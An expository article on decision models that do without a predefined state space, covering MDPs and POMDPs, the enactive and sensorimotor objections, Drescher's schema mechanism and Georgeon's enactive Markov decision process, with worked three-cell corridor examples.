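# Decision models without a predefined state space: enactive and sensorimotor formalisms

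## Decision models with a fixed list of states, and the enactive objection

A decision model describes mathematically what an agent can do in a world over time, what can happen as a result and which results count as good. Most such models begin with a state space, the set of all situations the world can be in. Enactive and sensorimotor models begin instead with an agent's actions and the sensory input that results, and treat the two as one unit. The word "enactive" comes from cognitive science, where Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced it in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). The mathematical models come from several fields, including robotics, developmental psychology and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error.

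### Markov decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four items:

- $S$, a finite set of states of the world;
- $A$, a finite set of actions;
- $T$, the transition function, where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the world ends up in state $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
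- $R$, the reward function, where $R(s,a)$ is the reward the agent can expect at once for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

The next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, and earlier history adds nothing. This is the Markov property. In an MDP the agent always sees which state it is in, so its behaviour can take the form of a policy $\pi$, a rule that assigns an action to each state. The value of a policy is the reward it earns in the long run, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

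$$V_\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s' \in S} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V_\pi(s')$$

There is one such equation for each state, and together they have exactly one solution. In each state, an optimal policy picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus discounted future value. The policy assigns an action to each state in the list $S$, and the sum in each equation runs over $S$, so we must specify the states before we can write the equations.

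An agent that learns need not know $T$ or $R$ in advance, but it usually still receives the state. In the basic loop in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the environment first gives the agent its current state, and the agent then acts. The textbook adds that part of the state is often hidden in real systems, so the agent may need memory.

The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) covers that case. It adds a finite set of observations and a function $O$, where $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after taking action $a$ and landing in state $s'$. The agent keeps a belief state $b$, which gives every state $s$ a probability $b(s)$. After each action and observation it computes a new belief by Bayes' rule:

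$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s \in S} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum uses the old probabilities to compute how likely each state is after the action. Multiplying by $O$ then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four cells in a row. The third is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way. If there is no room to move, the agent stays put. Suppose it starts with probability 1/3 on each ordinary cell, moves east and does not see the goal. Its beliefs for cells 1, 2 and 4 are then 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. This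 belief summarises everything in the agent's history that is relevant to its location, so the agent can choose actions from the belief as it would have from the state.

Even when the state is hidden, the model still has a fixed list of states, and the agent is uncertain only about which state is the current one. Kaelbling and colleagues treat the POMDP as a planning problem that presupposes a "complete and correct model of the world dynamics", and they count the need to list the states one by one as a weakness of their methods.

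### A corridor of three cells

A smaller example is easier to work by hand. A corridor has three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from west to east, with a wall at each end. The agent stands in one cell and faces east or west. It can step forward, turn round, or touch what is directly ahead. A step moves it to the next cell unless a wall is in the way, in which case it bumps into the wall and stays where it is. When it touches, it feels either a wall or empty space. A turn reverses its heading and always feels the same.

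The designer's model has six states, three cells times two headings: 1E, 1W, 2E, 2W, 3E and 3W. Every transition probability is 0 or 1. For example, a step in 1E always leads to 2E, and a step in 3E always leads back to 3E. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for a step that moves the agent, −1 for a bump and 0 for everything else. An agent that sees its state then does best to turn in 1W and 3E, where it faces a wall, and to step in the other four states.

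If the state is hidden, the agent begins with probability 1/6 on each of the six states. It touches and feels empty space, which rules out 1W and 3E and leaves 1/4 on each of the others. It then steps forward successfully, so the candidates are now 2E, 3E, 1W and 2W. It touches again and feels a wall, which leaves 3E and 1W at 1/2 each. No further action can separate these two, because the corridor is the same from either end and any sequence of actions produces the same sensations from both. Which end is east makes no difference to anything the agent could do or feel, so it can only find out whether it has zero, one or two free cells ahead. It can therefore distinguish only three situations where its designer distinguishes six.

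The corridor also fits the definition of $O$ rather badly, because that definition makes an observation depend on the action and the state in which the agent lands. An agent that has just stepped and now stands in 3E may have moved there from cell 2, or it may have bumped into the wall without leaving cell 3. The bump is a feature of the transition, so the action and the final state do not determine whether it occurred. Kaelbling and colleagues note in a footnote that the observation may also depend on the previous state, and that one can convert such a model to the standard form by enlarging the state space. The issue is mathematically minor, but it does suggest that "step and bump" is a more natural unit here than "being in 3E".

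### The enactive objection

Enactivists object that in these models the designer describes the world with a complete list of states before the agent has done anything, whereas a living thing arrives at its own distinctions by acting. A designer who writes down six states has already decided what there is to know about the corridor. On the enactive view, that decision is a large part of what a theory of cognition should explain.

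Thompson (2025), in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, repeats the short definition of enaction from *The Embodied Mind*, "a history of structural coupling that brings forth a world". Structural coupling is the continuing mutual adjustment of an organism and its surroundings. Varela, Thompson and Rosch rejected a "pregiven" world, one whose features somebody could specify without mentioning what the perceiver does. *The Embodied Mind* also has a more workable definition, which *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* reproduces. It says that perception consists in perceptually guided action, and that cognitive structures emerge from the recurring sensorimotor patterns that make such guidance possible. An engineer can use the second half of this definition because a program can record the repeated action and sensing from which the structures emerge.

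The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* explains the idea with sucrose. Sucrose has its chemical properties whether or not bacteria exist, but it is food only because some organisms can metabolize it. A state list of molecules and concentrations would include sucrose but would not record that it is food.

Many cognitive scientists accept the example but not the conclusion. In the comments on Thompson's blog post *The Enactive Approach*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini objected that nobody disputes that organism and environment are coupled. He wanted an explanation of how the organism manages the coupling so well, and the mainstream one is that it has an internal model of its body and surroundings, which is a representation. Thompson replied that "representation" explains little until someone specifies what carries the content, what the content is and how brain activity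 comes to have it. Piccinini thought that existing theories of content go a fair way towards this, but Thompson disagreed. The dispute matters less for the design of agents than one might expect, because an agent that learns has to store something, whatever one calls it, and the objection to a fixed state list is about who chose the terms in which the agent stores it.

A second source of the objection is the sensorimotor theory of perception. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) describe engineers who steer an underwater vessel by remote control after a sea monster has mixed up the cables. No dial or lever has its old meaning, but by pressing buttons and watching how the panel changes, the engineers can work out which levers move the vessel and which lights belong to which sensors. They hold that the brain is in a similar position, since nothing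 about a nerve signal marks it as visual or tactile. In their account, vision differs from touch in the rules by which sensations change with movement, called sensorimotor contingencies. Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, defines one as a quantifiable regularity between an action and its sensory consequences, such as the softness that a hand finds by squeezing a sponge. Researchers have since restated the idea in terms of dynamical systems.

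O'Regan and Noë's most relevant example is the straight line. If the eye moves along an infinitely long straight line, the same receptors stay stimulated. This remains true even if the optics distort the image or the optic nerve scrambles the signal, so an agent could detect straightness without knowing what any of its receptors stands for. The corridor has similar regularities. If the agent turns after a bump and then tries three steps, it moves twice and bumps again. This rule involves no cells or headings, and it would hold however the sensations were relabelled.

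Unlike a new agent, the engineers already know that there is a vessel with cameras and arms, and that it moves in three dimensions, so they only have to match levers to parts. An agent with no description of its world would have to discover that there are parts. The experimental evidence does not show how it could do this. Pak cites Held and Hein's study of kittens, in which only the animal whose own movements changed what it saw learned to recognise a drop. Thompson cites Mark Wexler's finding that people judge depth and shape differently when they produce the visual change themselves than when someone moves them in the same way. Both results indicate that self-produced movement matters to perception, but a modeller could accommodate them within a POMDP by letting the observations include the agent's own motor commands.

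The psychologist James Gibson used the term *affordance* for a possibility of action that a situation offers to a particular agent. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, give "graspable", "climbable" and "passable" as examples, which make sense only relative to a body. Readers of Gibson disagree about how far affordances depend on the agent. Rafiee and Sutton describe them as emerging through interaction, while Nanay, in *Perception, cognition, action*, takes Gibson to mean things in the environment that exist independently of us and are there to be picked up. If affordances exist beforehand, a designer can add a column to the state table to record that 2E affords a move and 3E does not, but if they come into being with the agent's skills, the table will need new columns as the agent learns.

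Several of the later algorithms use a unit that comes from Jean Piaget's studies of child development, the sensorimotor scheme. A scheme is a repeatable pattern, such as grasping, in which movement and sensation belong together, and Piaget held that an infant's early knowledge consists of these schemes. *Artificial Interactionism* (Guillermin and Georgeon, 2022) describes this tradition as holding that an agent constructs its perception, and a working account of its present situation, out of its interactions, rather than receiving percepts from outside and then reasoning about them.

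The philosopher Susan Hurley named the opposing picture the "classical sandwich", in which perception is input from the world, action is output to it, and cognition is the filling. In her 2008 paper *The shared circuits model (SCM)*, she proposed replacing these successive stages with layers that each join perception to action. She claimed that such layers could do a significant part of the work usually assigned to central cognition, but explicitly not all of it. A model can abandon the sandwich and still use representations. Hurley showed no hostility to them, and Nanay describes a family of models in which perception, cognition and action all influence one another and all involve representations.

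In a POMDP, what the agent observes depends on what it does, so it is hardly a passive observer. Kaelbling and colleagues draw no line between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Rafiee and Sutton accordingly include POMDPs among the frameworks that capture part of the link between action and perception. Yet the agent still handles perception and action in separate stages, with a state estimator that turns observations into beliefs and a policy that turns beliefs into actions. Guillermin and Georgeon call perception "isolated" when the processes behind it, however elaborate, run independently of those that select actions. A Bayesian estimator fits this description because its update formula contains neither the policy nor the reward. Guillermin and Georgeon propose reversing the cycle, so that the agent acts first and its input is the outcome of the attempt.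 But this reversal would not by itself remove the fixed set of states $S$, against which the objection is strongest.

### Three meanings of "no predefined state space"

Authors who reject a predefined state space may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

**(a) The modeller has a state set, but the agent is not given it.** The corridor program keeps track of cell and heading, while the agent receives only moves, bumps and touches. *Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2018) makes this distinction for a robot: an external observer treats the robot's position as its state, while the enactive agent selects among interactions that it knows. An ordinary POMDP agent does not satisfy (a), because it has the full list of states and the transition probabilities, even though it lacks the current state. Claim (a) is the weakest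 of the three and the easiest to satisfy, since the modeller only has to withhold the list.

**(b) States are constructed from experience.** Here the agent forms its own situations out of its history, the sequence of its actions and observations so far. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, supply the mathematics. With finite sets $A$ of actions and $\mathcal{O}$ of observations, the set of all finite histories is

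$$\mathcal{H} = \bigcup_{n=0}^{\infty} (A \times \mathcal{O})^n$$

An environment is then a function that takes a history and a next action and returns probabilities for the next observation. It contains no world states. The agent has a function that maps each history to one of a finite set of its own states, and it treats histories with the same state alike. In the corridor, it might map every history that ends in a bump or in the feel of a wall to the same state. It would then treat 1W and 3E as a single situation without a notion of either. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning after deployment, likewise uses "state" for the agent's compression of its history and warns against confusing this with the state of an MDP.

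Bowling and Elelimy, however, keep the grouping of histories fixed, and the agent learns only which policy to follow over the groups. If a designer chose the groups, the model still has a fixed list, now in the agent instead of the world. Claim (b) in full requires that experience also shape the grouping.

**(c) No complete state set exists, even for the modeller.** Rafiee and Sutton come close to this when they write that the world "exceeds any finite description". They connect this with the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is orders of magnitude larger than any agent in it. But a list of states too long for any agent to hold may still exist, so the size of the world supports (a) and (b) but does not settle (c).

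Enactivism does not settle (c) either. Thompson denies that "bringing forth" a world is idealism, and compares an organism's world to a biological niche. Noë long resisted the phrase and held that we make experience, not the world. Someone who described both the bacterium and the sucrose could presumably work out from the chemistry which molecules are food.

Once $A$ and $\mathcal{O}$ are fixed, the set of histories can itself serve as a state set. It has the Markov property because the present history and the next action determine the probabilities of what follows. The *Position* paper points out that such states are of little use to a learner, since each history occurs only once, but the set is still complete. Anyone who defends (c) therefore has to deny that a complete list of possible actions or observations exists, and a claim about hidden states of the world will not be enough.

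This also limits what experiments can show. The variables in a simulation's program form a state set, so no simulation, however rich, can be an instance of (c). An agent that learns its way around a simulated corridor without access to those variables can demonstrate (a), and one that also forms its own groups of histories can demonstrate (b).

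## Drescher's schema mechanism

Gary Drescher, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program that starts with almost no knowledge of a small simulated world and learns about it roughly as Piaget thought infants learn about theirs. Drescher sketched the idea in a working paper, *Suggestions for Genetic A.I.*, tested a partial version for *A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning* (1987), and completed it in a doctoral thesis, *Made-up minds* (1989), which became a book in 1991. In *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined*, Ramstad (1993) rebuilt most of the program from these descriptions and explained in detail how it works.

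The simulated infant has a fixed body, one hand and one eye, and lives on a grid of seven by seven cells. It has ten actions, which move its hand or its gaze one cell in any of four directions, or close or open the hand. It also has about 140 sensors, which Drescher calls items, and each is on or off. Some register the position of the hand or the gaze, and others register touch, taste, or whether something is in a particular cell of the visual field. Two objects, one of them within reach, are also on the grid and occasionally move between a few home positions.

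The items' names, such as "hand closed", are only for human readers. The program receives 140 unlabelled bits and has no information about which sensors belong together or which actions affect them.

### Schemas and composite actions

A schema has three parts, written context/action/result. An example is "object at the fingers/grasp/holding something". It predicts what will happen if the infant performs the action in that context, and does not tell the infant to perform it. Holmes and Isbell, in *Schema Learning*, write the reliability of a schema with context $C$, action $a$ and result $R$ as

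$$\mathrm{Rel}(C \xrightarrow{a} R) = \Pr(R_{t+1} \mid C_t, a_t)$$

This resembles an MDP's transition function, but a schema specifies only a few items and leaves the rest open. A full transition table over 140 binary items could need up to $2^{140}$ (about $10^{42}$) rows for each action.

The program can chain reliable schemas when the result of one supplies the context of another. In the book's version, whenever the program finds a schema with a new result, it creates a composite action with that result as its goal. To carry out "move the hand to position P", it works backwards from the goal through reliable schemas until it finds one that applies now, performs that schema's action, and continues from there. The route depends on where the hand starts. The program looks for the effects of a composite action in the same way as for the original ten actions.

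### Marginal attribution

The program starts with ten bare schemas, one per action, each with no context or result. Drescher's method, marginal attribution, first looks for results that an action makes more likely, even if they remain rare, and then for the conditions that make them reliable. Searching directly for reliable schemas would miss results that depend on an unknown condition, because such results usually fail to appear.

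In an invented example, the infant has acted 1,000 times at random, and 100 of those actions shifted its gaze one cell to the right. Something newly appeared at cell (1,1) of the visual field after 12 of these shifts, and after 18 of the other 900 actions. The rates are 12% and 2%, so their ratio is 6. If the threshold is 3, the program creates the schema "/look right/something at (1,1)", although its prediction is correct only 12% of the time.

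The program now compares how often this schema succeeds when each item is on and when it is off. Something was at (2,1), the next cell to the right, before 13 of the 100 shifts, and the prediction came true in 11 of those cases. It came true in only 1 of the other 87. The success rates are about 85% and 1%, so the program creates a second schema, "something at (2,1)/look right/something at (1,1)". If the gaze was at the same extreme right-hand position in both of the failures among the 13, more experience may lead the program to exclude that position too.

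Ramstad's version needed at least fifteen suitable trials to find such an exception, alternating between cases with the item on and off. In three of twenty runs, it found no schema about the limits of the gaze. Several refinements keep the statistics manageable. For example, when a reliable schema has already predicted a change, the program does not count that change as evidence about other actions. A parent schema also stops collecting data on cases that a more specific descendant covers.

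### Synthetic items and the hidden object

Some schemas remain unreliable whatever sensors the program adds to their contexts. One example is "/look at P/see the object", where P is one of the object's four home positions. The object is at P about a quarter of the time, and no sensor registers its position when it is out of view. But objects move on average only once every 200 steps. If the chance of a move is 1/200 at each step, an object seen at P ten steps ago has stayed there with probability $(199/200)^{10}$, or about 0.95. The schema is therefore unreliable overall but very reliable soon after a success, which Drescher calls local consistency.

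When the program finds this pattern, it creates a synthetic item, a new element that stands for whatever condition makes the schema succeed. The item turns on when the schema succeeds and off when it fails. Other reliable schemas can also change it by predicting its value. Without fresh evidence, the item keeps its value for as long as that value has typically lasted, then becomes "unknown".

Suppose the infant sees the object at P and then looks away until the object is out of view. On another occasion, the infant looks at P, finds nothing there and looks away in the same way. All 140 sensors may then read the same in both cases, so any logical combination of them would also have the same value, but the synthetic item is on in the first case and off in the second. Drescher was describing this in 1987 when he wrote of representing states that are "not mere logical combinations of other represented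 states". The agent's ontology now includes something like "object at P, whether or not I am looking". In a POMDP, the designer would have defined the object's position as a hidden state for the agent to estimate, but here the agent creates the hidden variable itself.

In the three-cell corridor, if the agent acts at random, a touch finds a wall half the time, but two thirds of the time if the previous touch did. A synthetic item for "/touch/wall" would amount to "wall ahead". The schema "no wall ahead/turn/wall ahead" has the same success rates, and its synthetic item would amount to "wall behind". Wall ahead, wall behind and neither are the only three situations that an agent in the corridor can distinguish. Whether Drescher's program would create both items depends on how much local consistency its designer requires, but the method does not require the six states.

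### What the simulated infant learned

Drescher ran the program for about a day on a Connection Machine, a parallel supercomputer. According to Ramstad, the program used over 4,000 processors and stopped when it ran out of memory, at roughly 7,400 schemas in the run the book describes. Chaput (2004), in *The Constructivist Learning Architecture*, gives 65,536 processors, which may be the total in the machine rather than the number the program used.

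The infant learned that closing its hand when an object is at its fingers grasps the object. It learned how its hand moves between neighbouring positions, and 55 of the 80 ways a shift of gaze moves an image from one visual cell to the next. With composite actions, it learned to bring its hand into view and to touch what it saw. It also built synthetic items for "touchable object at this position" and "visible object at this position", and schemas that linked the two, so it could expect to see an object that it could touch. These links between the senses are the best evidence that it had something like a concept of an object.

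That evidence came from single runs, but Ramstad's twenty runs confirmed eleven of the twelve kinds of simpler schema that Drescher had reported. In nine runs the program also unexpectedly learned that the hand should be open before a grasp if it is to end up closed. The simulation reopens a closed hand after three steps, so grasping with an already closed hand sometimes leaves it open. The runs could not confirm the most interesting result, Drescher's object-related synthetic items, because these depend on composite actions, which Ramstad did not get working. Ramstad also notes that neither the thesis nor the book analyses how well the program reached the situations it valued. The program is therefore much better evidence about learning a representation than about making decisions.

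### Attempts to control the growth

Chaput attributes the program's heavy memory use to four causes. The program adds conditions one at a time and leaves intermediate schemas behind. Each synthetic item is another candidate for the context and result of every schema, and each composite action adds a new bare schema. Finally, the program never deletes anything.

Chaput's remedy replaces marginal attribution with self-organizing maps, grids of nodes that adjust until each resembles a common pattern in the input. Each action has its own map, which receives the whole context and result together. After training, the program turns the nodes into schemas, freezes the map and trains a new level. With 100 nodes per map, the ten original actions can yield at most 1,000 schemas at the first level. The system ran on a laptop and reproduced the kinds of knowledge Drescher had reported, including synthetic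 items for objects.

The test was easier than the original, though. Chaput's world had one ball, which moved only when the infant moved it, and three visual details instead of Drescher's sixteen. Chaput's synthetic items also turn on when their schema has just succeeded, so they record a recent event, and it is less clear that they track an object while it is unobserved. The fixed maps limit growth, but they require a designer to decide in advance how much there is to learn at each level.

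Holmes and Isbell focused more on accuracy. They dropped the requirement of local consistency and let schemas predict the value of a synthetic item, where Drescher had relied on its average duration. In a small test problem called *flip*, whose hidden state changes with the agent's actions, their learner made wrong predictions 2% of the time, compared with 43% for the original rules. The original rules did slightly better without synthetic items, at 40%. They had kept synthetic items on for too long, which suggests that Drescher's method suits objects that stay put but does badly with conditions that change quickly. In another problem, with random hidden transitions, all versions had error rates of about 14%.

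When Holmes and Isbell trained their schema learner on recordings of nine Japanese speakers, the number of schemas grew too large. They had to delete weak schemas, limit contexts to two or three conditions and switch off synthetic items. With three conditions, the error during learning was 1.2%, compared with 30.3% for a predictor that always expected no change. This is a good result for predicting sensor readings with schemas, but they obtained it without synthetic items, the part of Drescher's design that creates new states.

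Filipo Perotto took a different approach with CALM, a learner for worlds that are partly deterministic and partly hidden. It can propose unobserved properties, and it keeps its search small by assuming that each variable depends on few others. Perotto's *A Computational Constructivist Model as an Anticipatory Learning Mechanism* argued that no earlier program had both convincingly implemented constructivism and coped with complex environments. *Anticipatory?*, a published commentary, called CALM "trivially constructivist". It granted that the program might model empirical abstraction, Piaget's term for drawing regularities from experience of things, but not reflective abstraction, in which a child reorganises what it knows by reflecting on its own operations. The same criticism could apply to Drescher's program, which adds items and actions but never changes its method of learning.

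### Does a perceptual context presuppose a world?

Georgeon and Ritter (2011), in *An intrinsically-motivated schema mechanism to model and simulate emergent cognition*, object to the form of the schema. They describe Drescher's program and its successors as recording triplets of perception, action and perception. They argue that a model that starts with perception in its contexts assumes what a follower of Piaget ought to explain. They also blame the triplets for the combinatorial growth, and propose using earlier interactions as contexts instead.

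Drescher has a partial defence, since the program is not told what the bits mean. It must discover by acting that two visual cells are neighbours, or that a certain touch goes with a certain sight. Holmes and Isbell say that schema learning has no predefined states because the sensor readings are the state. That is true, but somebody still chose the sensors. An item that comes on only when the hand is "closed and grasping something" already distinguishes holding an object from closing on air, and the cells of the visual field already divide space into places.

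Synthetic items answer a different part of the objection. They can extend the agent's ontology beyond the designer's list, and they can appear in the contexts of later schemas, so not every context is perceptual. Each one also represents what would happen if the infant did something, which is close to what Georgeon and Ritter want. But the program can only define a synthetic item through a schema, and that schema's results ultimately trace back to readings of the original 140 sensors. The criticism therefore holds for the starting point but is too strong for what the program builds from it.

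The triplet form does not fully explain the problem either. In the corridor, each action returns a single sensation, so the contexts "bump" and "step and bump" apply at the same moments. The difference matters on Drescher's grid, where the infant receives a whole visual field at every time step, whether or not it has just moved its eye.

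## The enactive Markov decision process

Georgeon and Ritter proposed using earlier interactions as contexts in one learning program. Two years later, Olivier Georgeon and other colleagues built a general decision model, the enactive Markov decision process (EMDP), which also uses the interaction as its basic unit. Georgeon (2013), in the blog post *Enactive Cognitive Architecture*, describes the model as inspired by the theory of enaction, and Georgeon, Wolf and Gay (2013), in *An Enactive Approach to Autonomous Agent and Robot Learning*, present a learning algorithm for it. In each cycle, the agent tries to carry out an interaction and receives in return either that interaction or another that occurred instead.

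### The model

An EMDP consists of four items, $(S, I, q, p)$:

- $S$, the set of states of the environment;
- $I$, the set of primitive interactions that the agent and its environment make possible together;
- $q$, where $q(s' \mid s,i)$ is the probability that the environment moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agent tries to enact interaction $i$;
- $p$, where $p(e \mid s,i)$ is the probability that the agent receives interaction $e$ after trying $i$ in state $s$.

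The intended interaction $i$ and the enacted interaction $e$ both belong to $I$. The attempt succeeds if $e = i$ and fails otherwise. The agent never receives $s$. According to Guillermin and Georgeon, the series of enacted interactions is its only source of information about the environment.

The three-cell corridor has five interactions: step (the agent moves), bump, turn, touch wall and touch empty. The set $S$ still contains the designer's six combinations of cell and heading. If the agent intends "step" in 3E, facing the east wall, $q$ leaves it in 3E and $p$ returns "bump". If it intends "touch empty" there, it receives "touch wall". Bumps no longer cause the problem they did in the standard POMDP, because $p$ depends on the state before the attempt.

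An intended interaction combines a command with an expectation. The online IDEAL Course's *Introduction to the sensorimotor paradigm* treats an interaction as a pair consisting of an experiment and its result. An agent that intends a pair performs the experiment and expects that result. If a different result follows, the agent has enacted a different pair. The agent compares $i$ with $e$ to find out at once whether its expectation was correct. A POMDP agent can do this only if its designer adds a mechanism for making predictions.

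On a robot, a primitive interaction may take a while. Guillermin and Georgeon describe it as a reference to a subprogram that runs a control loop. Their example is moving a touch sensor for a set time while the tactile signal stays within a certain range. The learning part of the agent handles only the loop's label, not the motor commands or sensor readings inside it.

### Acting first

Georgeon and his colleagues reverse the usual order of observing and then acting, so that each cycle begins with an attempt and ends with its outcome. The IDEAL Course's *Agent and robot design according to the embodied paradigm* notes that the starting point might seem arbitrary because the loop repeats indefinitely, but argues that it influences what people build. A designer who begins with observation tends to program the agent's input as a function of the state, $o = f(s)$, while one who begins with action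 programs it as the result of trying something in a state, $r = f(a,s)$. In the corridor, a sensor that always registered whether a wall was ahead would follow the first pattern. The corridor agent follows the second because it has to touch or bump to detect a wall.

In *Simultaneous Localization and Active Phenomenon Inference (SLAPI)*, Georgeon, Vidal and colleagues (2022) used the reversed cycle on a small wheeled robot. The command "forward" starts a movement that lasts one second, or less if the robot hits something or its floor sensors detect a line. The software then receives a code for how the movement ended. The code gives information about the floor and any obstacles only through their effect on that movement.

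In *Autonomous construction and exploitation of a spatial memory by a self-motivated agent*, Gay, Mille and colleagues (2016) avoid the word "observation" because they expect readers to assume that an observation depends only on the state of the environment, whereas a result also depends on the action. Observations do depend only on the state in many published models, but a POMDP's observation function, $O(s',a,o)$, includes the action. Starting a history with an action isn't specifically enactive either, since Bowling and Elelimy's histories also start that way. The case for reversing the cycle rather than using a POMDP therefore rests more on designers' habits than on the mathematics.

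Georgeon and Aha (2013) introduced radical interactionism in *The Radical Interactionism Conceptual Commitment*. It replaces observations and actions with sensorimotor interactions, which the IDEAL Course's *Introduction to radical interactionism* compares to the undefined terms of a mathematical system. The agent has to derive anything like an action or a percept from these interactions. Most cognitive models instead take percepts and actions as undefined and combine them into larger structures.

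In the corridor, "step" and "bump" come from the same motor command, but a radically interactionist agent is not given this information. It chooses among five interactions, while a conventional agent chooses among three actions. If it intends "bump" with a free cell ahead, it moves forward and receives "step". After enough such failures, it could group the interactions that always lead to the same results and so construct something like the action of going forward. The agent starts with less knowledge than a conventional one, so it has more to learn before it can do anything useful.

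Georgeon and his collaborators do not always insist on this. Gay and colleagues define interactions as pairs from the start, $I = A \times R$, where $A$ is a set of actions and $R$ is a set of results. The software for the wheeled robot lists its seven actions and twelve outcomes separately.

### Valences in place of rewards on states

The designer gives each interaction a valence, a fixed number $v(e)$, and programs the agent to seek interactions with high valences and avoid those with low ones. Valences are used instead of a reward, which is not among the four items of an EMDP. Georgeon, Marshall and Gay called this interactional motivation in *Interactional Motivation in Artificial Systems* (2012) and placed it between extrinsic motivation, such as a reward for reaching a goal, and intrinsic motivation, such as curiosity. Like intrinsic motivation, it is defined without reference to the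 environment's state, but it also lets the designer specify the agent's inborn preferences explicitly.

The IDEAL Course's *Interactional motivation in agents and robots* illustrates the difference with an agent that seeks food. In reinforcement learning, the designer would give a positive reward to the states in which the agent reaches food. With interactional motivation, the designer gives a positive valence to biting something and tasting good food. The designer doesn't have to list which things are food, and the agent may discover edible things the designer never thought of.

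The advantage is smaller than it looks. In a simulation, somebody still has to program which things taste good when the agent bites them, but in $p$ instead of the reward function. With a robot, the environment determines what happens after a bite, but whoever builds the taste sensor decides what registers as good. A conventional reinforcement learner whose reward came from the same sensor could discover new food just as well.

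In *Designing Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2012), Georgeon and Sakellariou call valence "proclivity". They explain that their agent enacts interactions for their own sake, while "reward" suggests acting for the sake of an outcome. This fairly describes how the designer assigns valences, but I think it fits the agent's choices less well.

 Their own agent learns to put up with an interaction worth −1 when it leads to one worth 5.

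Valences also work in an environment that has no states to reward. The IDEAL Course's *Agent implementation according to the embodied paradigm* gives a twenty-line program, with four lines for the environment. Experiment 1 always produces result 1, any other experiment produces result 2, and the environment stores nothing. The agent in this version has no valences and only predicts results. It repeats an experiment until it has predicted the result correctly four times in a row. The program then sets a variable called "mood" to "bored", and the agent switches experiments.

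The IDEAL Course's *Implementation of interactional motivation* keeps the environment but replaces prediction with valences, −1 for experiment 1 with its result and +1 for experiment 2 with its result. The agent tries experiment 1 once, then switches to experiment 2 and repeats it forever. If several interactions had positive valences, the agent would settle on the first of these it tried, even if another had a higher valence.

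As an EMDP, this environment has a state set $S$ with one member, and $p$ depends only on $i$. In reinforcement learning, this is a multi-armed bandit problem. The example shows that a designer can define valences without mentioning states, but a one-member state set still describes the environment completely.

### The corridor with valences

Suppose the corridor's designer chooses these valences:

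$$v(\text{step})=5,\quad v(\text{bump})=-5,\quad v(\text{touch wall})=-1,\quad v(\text{touch empty})=0,\quad v(\text{turn})=-1$$

If an agent follows a fixed rule that depends only on the last enacted interaction, it must do the same thing after every successful step, whether there is a free cell or a wall ahead. It can step again, touch or turn. The table shows the agent's best possible performance with each choice, and also includes a rule that depends on the last two interactions.

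| What the agent does after a step | Cycle it settles into | Average valence per interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Steps again | step, step, bump, turn | 1.0 |
| Touches, and turns only if it feels a wall | step, touch empty, step, touch wall, turn | 1.6 |
| Turns | step, turn | 2.0 |
| Steps if the interaction before was a turn, and turns if it was a step | step, step, turn | 3.0 |

With a memory of one interaction, the agent can do no better than shuttle between two neighbouring cells. With a memory of two, it can cross the whole corridor in two moves, turn and cross back, earning 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 every three interactions, an average of 3.0. If it starts in the middle cell, it bumps once, turns, and then follows this cycle. Even an agent that could see its state would not average more than 3.0, because no agent can move more than twice without turning.

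Within this cycle, "turn, step" occurs only when there is one free cell ahead, and "step, step" only when there is none. The pairs therefore function as states, although the agent has no concept of a cell or a heading.

The best cycle doesn't include touching, but touching can be worthwhile at the start. Suppose the agent begins in a random state and its first step succeeds. A wall is now ahead with probability 1/2. If there is a wall, touching it loses 1 point instead of the 5 lost by bumping into it, a gain of 4. If there is no wall, the touch wastes one interaction, worth 3.0 points on average. The expected gain from touching is (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5 points, so the agent should touch before it steps again, only to learn whether a wall is ahead.

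### Translation to and from a POMDP

In 2015 Georgeon and two colleagues published *Modeling biological agents beyond the reinforcement-learning paradigm*. Guillermin and Georgeon give three differences between their formalism and reinforcement learning in a POMDP: the cycle starts with the agent, input and output belong to the same set, and no reward is a function of the states. None of these differences takes the model outside the class of POMDPs.

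To translate an EMDP with valences, keep $S$ and let the actions and the observations both be $I$. Then set

$$T(s,i,s') = q(s' \mid s,i), \qquad \Pr(e \mid s,i) = p(e \mid s,i), \qquad R(s,i) = \sum_{e \in I} p(e \mid s,i)\,v(e)$$

The result is a POMDP whose observations depend on the state before the action. It can be put in standard form by adding the last enacted interaction to each state, much as Kaelbling and colleagues suggest. In the corridor, the formula gives $R(\text{1E},\text{step}) = 5$ and $R(\text{3E},\text{step}) = -5$. This is an ordinary reward on states and actions, and for steps it is five times the designer's original reward of 1 for a move and −1 for a bump. Under any policy, every history has the same probability in both models and the expected total reward is the same, so the two models have the same optimal policies. Anyone who knew $q$ and $p$ could also track the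 hidden state with the usual belief update, except that the probability of the outcome now depends on the old state and so belongs inside the sum.

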